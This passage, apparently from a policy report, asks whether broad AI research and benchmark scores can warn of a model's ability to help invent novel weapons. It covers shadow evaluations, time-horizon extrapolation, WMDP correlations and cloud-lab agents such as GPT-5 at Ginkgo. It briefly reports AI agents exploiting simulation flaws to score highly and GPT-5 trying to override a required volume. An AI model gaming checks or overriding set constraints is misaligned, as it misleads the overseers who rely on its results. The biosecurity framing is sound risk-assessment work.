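OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), an early September post that Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. So OpenAI's claim covers carrying out research that somebody else has framed, but not coming up with an unfamiliar idea and recognizing that it matters.

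METR's autumn review, which found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, is the closest thing to an outside check on such numbers. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR warned that its measure consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The estimate that some staff worked 12 times faster came from informal votes on Slack.

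Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible and will get stronger as automated research gets better. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, makes the broader complaint that nearly all the useful evidence on this subject depends on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

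### Research that nobody can mark automatically

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences to see whether AI systems can do open-ended research. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. They cite experiments in which organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The results suggested that a different committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

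Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper and asked people who had written the paper to grade the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the open web.

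The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the problems arose after the agents formed their first hypotheses. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within its first 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no good method existed. The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same problems that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished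 with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Anthropic's red-teamers had found similarly weak judgement in Opus 4.6. A research proxy needs separate scores for engineering and judgement, because a single average would have given these agents respectable marks for work that the experts thought had failed. Separate scores also matter because a skilled person could supply the missing judgement and leave the engineering to the model.

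Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered one question thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Anyone who builds a research proxy by guessing which skills AI will acquire last could easily make the same mistake about which parts of research are hard for AI.

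Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are also co-authors of the study. Some of the study's core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team did repeat one of the two experiments with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, although that agent found a real dataset where the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. The result is good evidence of what these models could do in mid-2026, but stronger models have come out since, so it is much weaker evidence of what models can do now.

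The weakness in judgement might not last, either. The AI reviewer seemed to recognize bad papers. If it can recognize good ones too, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, and research judgement could improve quickly. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

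Other evidence about AI research agents is often hard to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined the public record of 24 systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Also, only 38% of the systems had a described method for checking that a result was new. This novelty figure is less certain, because the reviewers agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code. It still matters most for novel weapons, because a system can score well on many research tests by rediscovering published work.

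Evaluators can avoid part of the problem in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm a result whoever produced it. Ding and colleagues count theorem provers, and programs that search for better algorithms, among the successes that are easiest to audit. Solving an open problem is therefore better evidence of new work than passing an exam or getting a paper into a workshop. However, a proof checker can't establish whether the problem was worth solving, and biologists have to wait for experiments to confirm their results, while a proof check takes seconds.

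### How much warning a trend could give

If horizons keep growing exponentially, anyone can estimate how long it will be before they reach a project of a given size. Suppose the project would take a skilled person *H* hours, the horizon is now *h* hours, and it doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the horizon will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *H* and solving for *t* gives the warning time:

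*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Take a project of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, and a horizon of 16 hours. The project is 125 times longer than the horizon, which is just under seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that leaves about 28 months. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | *H* | *h* | *d* | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2,000 hours | 16 hours | 4 months | 28 months |
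| Doubling time since 2024, as METR estimated it in January 2026 | 2,000 hours | 16 hours | 89 days | 20 months |
| Doubling time since 2019, as METR first estimated it | 2,000 hours | 16 hours | 7 months | 49 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2,000 hours | 3.1 hours | 4 months | 37 months |
| Project divides into pieces of up to 200 hours | 200 hours | 16 hours | 4 months | 15 months |
| Horizon in the relevant field is 100 times shorter | 2,000 hours | 0.16 hours | 4 months | 54 months |

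For an unspecified threat, nobody knows *H*. The logarithm limits the resulting error, because a project ten times larger adds only about 13 months at a four-month doubling time. But an assessor who can only estimate the work at between 200 and 20,000 hours still gets a range of 15 to 41 months.

The model's horizon may not need to reach *H*. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could split up the work. If a team can divide a weapons project in the same way, the model's horizon needs to be only as long as the longest piece. However, slow or difficult physical work could delay a project long after a model becomes able to do the intellectual work.

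These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, mainly because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has too few long tasks to do this for the best models. The 16 hours in the table is therefore a lower bound. If the true horizon was 64 hours, the estimate in the starting example shrinks by eight months. The calculation also extends the trend to a project 125 times longer than anything METR can reliably measure, with no evidence that the doubling time will stay the same.

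The countdown also starts with the model that METR measured, and some of the time has already passed. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had not published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it often takes longer to publish the result.

Even if the trend in time horizons gave an accurate date, it would apply only to work with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and work on an unspecified threat can have neither. Inventing a novel weapon would take the kind of judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, and AI systems could acquire that judgement earlier or later than the trend suggests.

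## How much broad tests reveal about ability in one dangerous field

Any use of research ability as a proxy assumes that AI models that do well in many fields also tend to do well in a field nobody has tested. Researchers can check this assumption in fields that have tests by hiding one field's scores and trying to predict them from the others. They can't run this check on an unspecified threat, so they have to extrapolate from fields they can test.

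### Predicting one test from the others

Models that score higher on one existing test tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The median correlation was 0.73 overall. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

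Researchers often turn many correlated tests into one general score with a method called principal component analysis. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it like this:

1. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test, then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The rescaled score is *z* = (score − mean) / standard deviation.
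2. They found the weights that make the sum *g* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *wₙzₙ* vary as much as possible between models, where *n* is the number of tests and the squared weights add up to 1. The result, *g*, is a model's general score.
3. They divided the variance of *g* by *n*. This gives the share of all the variation in the table that lies along one dimension.
4. They compared *g* with the models' scores on a separate test.

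If three tests each have a correlation of 0.7 with the other two, their weights are equal, the variance of *g* is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, and its share of the total variance is 2.4 / 3 = 80%. Three uncorrelated tests would still give a share of a third, so the figure means little unless readers know the number of tests.

For the last step, an assessor can fit a straight line that predicts the separate test from *g*, then calculate how much of the variation the line explains:

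*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose five models have the following invented scores on a biology test. The best line is 50 + 10.5 × *g*.

| Model | General score *g* | Biology score | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 45 | 39.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| D | 1 | 60 | 60.5 | −0.5 |
| E | 2 | 75 | 71 | 4 |

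The squared errors add up to 147.5 and the squared differences from the average add up to 1,250, so *R*² is 0.88. But *R*² depends heavily on how spread out the models' scores are. If the assessor fits a new line to only B, C and D, it drops to 0.52. Even with all five models, the prediction for C is ten points too high.

### How strong the common factor is

Several groups have done this with real scores. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the more recent of those benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models.

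| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 70.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models, before chat training | 12 | 78.3% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of 89 models | 12 | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Tests created since 2023 | About half |

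Epoch AI's figure is probably lower because its tests cover a wider range of tasks, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. The share seems to shrink as the tests become more varied, which matters for unspecified threats because inventing a weapon is presumably less like any of these tests than they are like one another.

Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions of ability there are. Some use factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 44 tests, while an earlier study found three in 27 tasks. Zhu points out that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

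Zhu also tested predictions directly, because a large common factor doesn't guarantee accurate ones. For each of four tests of professional work and tool use, he predicted scores from the other eleven tests in the set. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a combination of three factors explained 81%. The typical error with the average was just under half a standard deviation, which is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but too large to rank two similar models.

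However, the other three tests of professional work were always included, and Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four would have been a stricter check. An assessor worried about an unspecified threat has no tests from the relevant field, so the 77% probably overstates how well a broad score would work.

Release date also explained about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. When he adjusted every test for release date, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found something similar with model size. He argues that the general ability researchers extract from test scores is often a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

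A general score is better for showing that models have gained biology knowledge since last year than for showing which of two new models is more dangerous.

### What the biology and chemistry tests show

The most direct evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that someone could misuse. Ren and colleagues found that general scores correlated with WMDP knowledge at 0.875 for biology and 0.811 for chemistry. They reported these as negative numbers because they gave models credit for *lacking* the knowledge. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the open-model developer Ai2, reports a correlation of 0.89 for WMDP as a whole across 100 models that anyone can download. Squaring these correlations suggests that general ability accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the variation in WMDP scores.

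But both studies measured general ability partly with questions related to the dangerous field. Ren and colleagues built their general score partly from MMLU and MedQA, which include questions on biology and medicine. Ai2 included WMDP itself among the 16 benchmarks from which it estimated general reasoning. Both correlations are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be for a field with no tests.

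Ren and colleagues also compared WMDP scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to make each model. For biology this correlation was 0.911, slightly stronger than the correlation with the general score. An assessor in 2024 could have predicted a model's score on hazardous biology questions at least as well from its training compute as from a dozen broad tests. A research proxy would have to predict better than training compute to be worth using, and these studies don't show that it does.

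*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) provides some evidence from newer models. It analyses how 29 models did on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. Scores in biology and medicine correlated at 0.87 with overall ability. However, those subjects supplied 122 of the 428 questions, so the overall result is partly based on the scores it is supposed to predict. The exam had only 22 usable chemistry questions, too few for a reliable estimate.

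All of these tests require written answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict whether someone can complete the laboratory work. Models' ability also varies within biology. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models beat experts most clearly when tasks are well documented and involve a lot of code, and stay closer to expert level when tasks need biological creativity. For a novel weapon, that creativity matters more than coding or following documented methods.

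AI models' biology scores have risen along with their scores in other fields. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the top score on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, more than quadrupled. The shared rise alone is weak evidence that broad tests reveal ability in biology, because scores on almost any two AI benchmarks rose over those years.

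SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index, so a better check is now possible. Someone could remove the effect of release date from both indexes and see whether models that are unusually good in general for their date are also unusually good at biology. SecureBio's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

### One ability, or many that rise together

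For unknown weapons, the reason benchmark scores rise together matters more than how strongly they are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

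In the deep world, models would get better at inventing weapons even if nobody trained them to. In the contingent world, they would get better only at what developers work on, and presumably no AI company trains its models to invent weapons. A broad score would then keep rising but would be weak evidence of how well models can invent weapons.

The contingent world is not entirely reassuring, though, because developers do train models on ordinary biology and chemistry, and much of that skill would carry over to a weapons project. Skill in AI research or mathematics would not carry over to biology. An assessor who isn't sure which world is real should therefore give more weight to harmless research tasks in biology and chemistry than to AI research scores, even though those scores are easier to get.

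Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent view. After it removed the general factor, a weak second dimension remained. Models that scored high on this dimension were good at operating computers and other multi-step tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and this had not also produced exceptional mathematical ability. But the dimension was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

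Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

### Carrying a method from one field to another

Cross-domain problem solving sometimes means borrowing a method. For example, scientists have used a model of how ribosomes move along a strand of RNA to study traffic jams. This requires noticing that the two problems have the same form, as well as knowing about both ribosomes and traffic.

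Broad exams don't test whether a model can connect knowledge from different subjects. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers subjects from mathematics to linguistics, but each question is filed under one subject and the marks are added up. A model that knew eight subjects and never connected them could get the same total as one that connected them easily.

Sharma and colleagues found that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the main differences in how models responded to HLE questions, which means that models strong in one subject tend to be strong in the others. But this common factor comes from comparing models, so it can't show whether any single model used chemistry to solve a problem in biology.

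They also report that one factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variation. That figure mostly reflects the length of the exam, because their formula gets closer to 100% as the number of questions grows. With 428 questions, it would give about 98% even if the common factor explained only 9% of the variation in each question.

Few tests come close to measuring whether a model can move a method from one field to another. BioMysteryBench requires both computation and biology, but bioinformaticians combine those every day. The mirror-biology exercise is better, because only someone who puts several fields together can see the danger, but it covers just one case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complicated board game repeatedly. So far there is little sign that they do. That weakness is related, but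 learning from one game to the next is different from moving a method between fields.

A proper test would compare each model's score on problems that combine fields with its own scores on the separate parts. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems that need only a method from one field, and 90% of problems that need only facts from another. If combining them added no difficulty and the two kinds of failure were unrelated, it should solve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of problems that need both. If it solves only 40%, something about combining them is hard for it. Assessors could then give it the same problems with the method named. A large improvement would show that the model can apply the method but has trouble identifying it unaided.

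The connection between fields would have to be new, or the model could reproduce it from its training data. Kirgis and colleagues' approach of using unpublished papers would help if assessors chose papers whose main contribution is a method borrowed from another field. There would be few such papers and the results would be noisy, but they would measure the ability to connect fields, which no average of scores in separate subjects can measure.

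### Specialized tools

Nearly all the evidence above concerns general-purpose language models. It doesn't apply to tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, or ESM 3, which can generate proteins. These tools, like the genome models used to design the new bacteriophages, would do badly on a broad test of research ability, however well they perform the tasks they were built for.

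These tools are still improving. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released in December 2025. RFdiffusion3 does work that used to take several specialized models, and it is about ten times faster than its predecessor. No general benchmark would have registered the change. Developers' safeguards do not make up for this gap in testing, because few models have them. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that fewer than 3% of the biology models in its dataset had any, although the most capable models tended to have more.

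The exception matters more when a general model operates the tool. The model's general score may show whether it can run the software and interpret the output, but the quality of the design depends largely on the tool. A better tool makes the pair more capable without changing the model's score. Assessors would have to test combinations of models and tools, and repeat the tests when either changes.

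Testing the tools by themselves is also difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a tool can solve some tasks in biological sequence benchmarks using only simple features such as sequence length, so a high score on those tasks may show very little biological ability.

### Knowledge removed from one field

A developer can also deliberately make a model weaker in a dangerous subject than its general ability would suggest, by leaving the subject out of the training data or by removing the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes one unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability. A broad score would make such a model look more dangerous than it is.

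Concentrating training on one field seems to have a smaller effect. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), CWM, a model built for programming, scored 78.1% on the WMDP biology questions, against 83.2% to 86.4% for three comparison models. CWM still had most of the biology knowledge that the questions cover.

Removing knowledge from a model reduces danger only while that knowledge stays removed. If someone might retrain a stolen copy, the model's general score could be a better guide to what the copy could do after retraining than its current biology score. The general score would also be a better guide when a model can answer biology questions but refuses to, because some biology tests count a refusal as a lack of ability.

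### Saturated tests and models beyond the observed range

A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI draws each benchmark as an S-shaped curve, with general ability along the bottom and the expected score up the side. In its simplest form the curve is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*g* − *d*)))

Here *d* is the test's difficulty and *s* is the steepness of the curve. With *s* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability adds 23 points. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98%, and one more unit adds about one point.

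Saturation can mislead an assessor in two ways. Real progress hardly moves the score, and the correlation with other tests falls because only noise separates the models. That lower correlation can make biology look independent of general ability when it isn't. Zhu cites a 2026 study in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks had already saturated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer give useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over all tasks would therefore understate those gains.

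Harder tests help only if they have enough questions at the right level. Sharma and colleagues found that the HLE questions they studied measure mid-range models most precisely and the strongest models much less precisely. Another 85 questions did not help distinguish the 29 models because none of the models could answer any of them.

The assumption that broad tests reveal ability in one dangerous field has the least support for the strongest models. An assessor can infer little about a model from a line fitted to much weaker ones, and a new leading model is always stronger than the models used to fit the line. All of the models in Ai2's study were released by March 2025, and those in Ren and colleagues' study are older. Epoch AI also notes that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test. A high correlation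 across models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation among Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors.

When the threat is unspecified, the assessor has to extrapolate to a different kind of work as well as to a stronger model. Zhu's error of half a standard deviation applies to models and tests like the ones he already had, so it doesn't cover either extrapolation.

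## AI agents in laboratories and cloud labs

Nearly all the tests described so far end when the model produces an answer, a program or a paper. In biology and chemistry, much of the research comes after that. Someone has to turn the plan into physical steps, notice when a step has gone wrong, and work out whether a strange result is a discovery or an error, such as a badly mixed solution. These tests don't measure most of those skills, which is why laboratory competence is treated as a separate indicator.

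The gap between AI's abilities in written and physical work may also widen. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI makes hypotheses very easy to produce, science becomes limited by the money, materials and equipment needed to test them. They expect faster progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. They also doubt that simulations can replace experiments, partly because AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulation to score highly without solving the real problem. If they are right, scores on written tests will improve faster than AI systems' abilities in the laboratory, and only laboratory tests will show when the gap closes.

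A *lab agent* is an AI system that plans experiments and directs instruments or people to carry them out. In a closed loop, the agent uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one.

### One loop, step by step

One of the best-documented closed loops connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a *cloud lab*, an automated laboratory where customers order and control experiments remotely. The lab belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the team used this system to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. A mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria and various chemicals produces the protein. The team ran six rounds of experiments over six months, testing 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates.

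People chose the problem, the protein and the measure of success, cost per gram. GPT-5 then supplied the hypotheses that start the loop, proposing ingredients and explaining why they might help. It suggested several ingredients central to the previous record before anyone showed it the paper describing that record. Staff bought the suggested ingredients that were commercially available. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not, so those ideas went untested.

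The next step is to write the protocol, the step-by-step instructions for the experiment. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, and GPT-5 only filled in the amounts of each ingredient. Smith and colleagues divided the work this way so that the model would explore the biology instead of debugging robot code. Each plate had 384 small wells and tested 78 mixtures four times each. Models can also write protocols themselves. UK AISI graded model-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory tests confirmed that a selection of them worked.

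Before software translated the designs into machine instructions, a checking program rejected any with impossible volumes, missing controls or ingredients the lab did not have. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed these checks. Of the 480 plates that ran, the team found fundamental design flaws in only two. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a required volume to make room for more ingredients. In the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with nothing but two sugars. The 0.4% error rate is for the model and the checking program together, so it doesn't show how often the model would have gone wrong alone. An earlier robotic chemistry system, *GPT-Lab* (2023), also needed programmed checks and retries to handle the model's mistakes.

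The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly the protein glowed. People prepared, loaded and unloaded the supplies, and dealt with unreliable data. In the first round, results from some wells with identical mixtures varied by more than 40%, which GPT-5 criticized in its notes. Staff changed several solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and tested the changes by hand. The typical variation then fell to 17%. Remote repair seems to be a normal part of such work, judging by the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

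It is less clear how far a model can be trusted to interpret data. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case in which cell therapy researchers gave GPT-5 Pro their experimental results. They found that it offered insights they had missed despite their expertise, and they compared its suggested follow-up experiments to a co-investigator's contribution. But this was a single case, and the people judging it knew the field well enough to recognize a good explanation. Results were weaker on *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of 129 problems in analysing biological data. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%, its Pro version 31.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 16%. The models often identified a warning sign in the data but continued with an analysis that the warning should have ruled out.

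Google's VERID system is an example of good practice at this step. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, it keeps an up-to-date digital model of the workbench and checks for collisions and mismatched containers before a robot moves. In a screening experiment with myoglobin, a muscle protein, the agent identified what seemed to be a better molecule, but controls showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs and supervise the robot.

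The last step is choosing the next experiment. In some rounds of the Ginkgo work, another AI model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. Designs with high scores did not clearly produce better results, and the mixtures kept improving in rounds without scoring. This is one more reason to doubt that AI reviewers can already tell good research from bad.

A narrower algorithm can also choose experiments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. Scientists had fixed the starting materials and the property to improve, and the article distinguishes choosing the next experiment toward a fixed goal from choosing what to study.

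### Where the 40% saving came from

The best mixture in the Ginkgo work made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Only part of that reduction was due to GPT-5.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The old mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams. The new one yielded 3.04 grams, so it must have cost about 422 × 3.04 = $1,283 per litre. The mixture became 23% cheaper and the yield rose by 27%. Each change accounts for roughly half of the saving per gram.

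Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old mixture's cost. Making every other ingredient free would have saved less than $168 per litre, but the actual saving was $393, so most of it came from using less extract and DNA. The standard workflow fixed those two amounts for every mixture. GPT-5 still had to find recipes that gave a high yield with less of the expensive ingredients, which is a real achievement. But after the third round, just before a jump in performance, staff improved the extract and the DNA and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper on the previous record, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

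The record also depends on manual work. Staff retested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, where yields are higher, probably because more oxygen gets in. The winning mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the robots' plates. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared in one standard laboratory test and nine in another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists as limitations the use of one main protein and one production system, and the need for experienced people to improve protocols and handle the ingredients.

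### Improving a procedure and finding something new

The Ginkgo work improved a known procedure. Whether lab agents can find something new matters more for novel weapons, and the evidence that they can is much weaker.

Claims of discovery have been hard to verify since the first lab agents based on language models appeared. Ding and colleagues recount that in 2023 Coscientist designed and ran chemical reactions, while ChemCrow gave a language model a set of expert chemistry tools. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Another system from that year, A-Lab, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but others later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

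The clearest small invention comes from a project in which GPT-5 directed people instead of robots. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on cloning. Cloning means joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining step. Scientists tested them and put the best results into the next prompt, without adding ideas of their own. In a separate round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

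Most of that gain came from a simple way of concentrating the bacteria, which improved the result 36-fold and was similar to an existing method. The new joining step, which used two added proteins, improved it 2.6-fold. As far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used those two proteins together in a practical laboratory method. Performance fell when the team left out one or both of them, which is good evidence that the idea worked for roughly the reason GPT-5 gave. OpenAI doesn't expect the new step to compete with the standard method for most purposes.

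The first results also overstated some improvements. The team tested each version once, and many of the best eight showed smaller improvements when retested. This is likely whenever someone picks the best of many noisy measurements, so an indicator should use only repeated results.

Two robotic systems from late 2026 are more independent but not obviously more inventive. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that designs and runs DNA experiments from a single typed request, while people restock chemicals and service the machines. In four tests, AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA, ran several protocols at once 3.2 times faster, stored digital data in DNA and recovered it exactly, and identified a known cancer mutation. Each test had a known right answer or an established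 standard. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) describes the other system, from the University of Toronto, as a laboratory that builds itself. The AI constructs its own digital model of the laboratory and has completed a real chemistry experiment. If this works in laboratories new to the AI, it would remove much of the setup that Ginkgo's staff did for GPT-5.

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden came closer to discovery. According to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, its system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses. The researchers chose some involving five amino acids, and robots tested them. The experiments uncovered little-explored interactions, including one in which a substance partly protects yeast from formic acid. However, the hypotheses came mainly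 from a logic program, and the language model was used later to help design the experiments. A score for the language model alone would therefore not capture what the whole system, and the people who narrowed its search, contributed to the new knowledge.

In a project at Anthropic, one of the company's models helped find leads to a new type of enzyme system, but 张 notes that scientists still did the laboratory work to verify them.

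Closed loops work better for improvement than for discovery because they need a result that can be measured quickly. OpenAI chose cloning partly because a cycle took one or two days and success was easy to count. Someone looking for an unknown effect may not know what to measure, and a loop that improves a given measurement doesn't help them work that out.

### What a cloud lab can do and whom it serves

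Ginkgo's cloud lab consists of carts that each hold one instrument, such as a centrifuge, an incubator or a machine for dispensing liquids. Robotic arms and a track move plates from cart to cart, and software runs many experiments on the same equipment at once. Because experiments share equipment, mixtures that should have incubated for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30 when the lab was busy.

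A lab like this produces a lot of data but very little material. Each mixture had a volume of 20 microlitres, so all 480 plates together held less than four litres. People grew the bacteria and prepared the extract for the robots on separate equipment, and an outside company produced the DNA in bulk. AutoDNA automates more of the process because it can make and read DNA itself. Neither system can run an experiment that needs an instrument or ingredient it doesn't have.

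Cloud lab customers order experiments remotely and may never meet the people running the machines, so the lab has to decide whom to serve and what to run. It can screen customers, by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate reason to order, and screen orders, by checking what the customer wants done. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA do both, and compare the ordered sequences with those of known dangerous organisms. A cloud lab could copy their customer checks almost unchanged, but its orders are harder to judge because they may describe ordinary operations on ordinary chemicals, with no sequence to look up.

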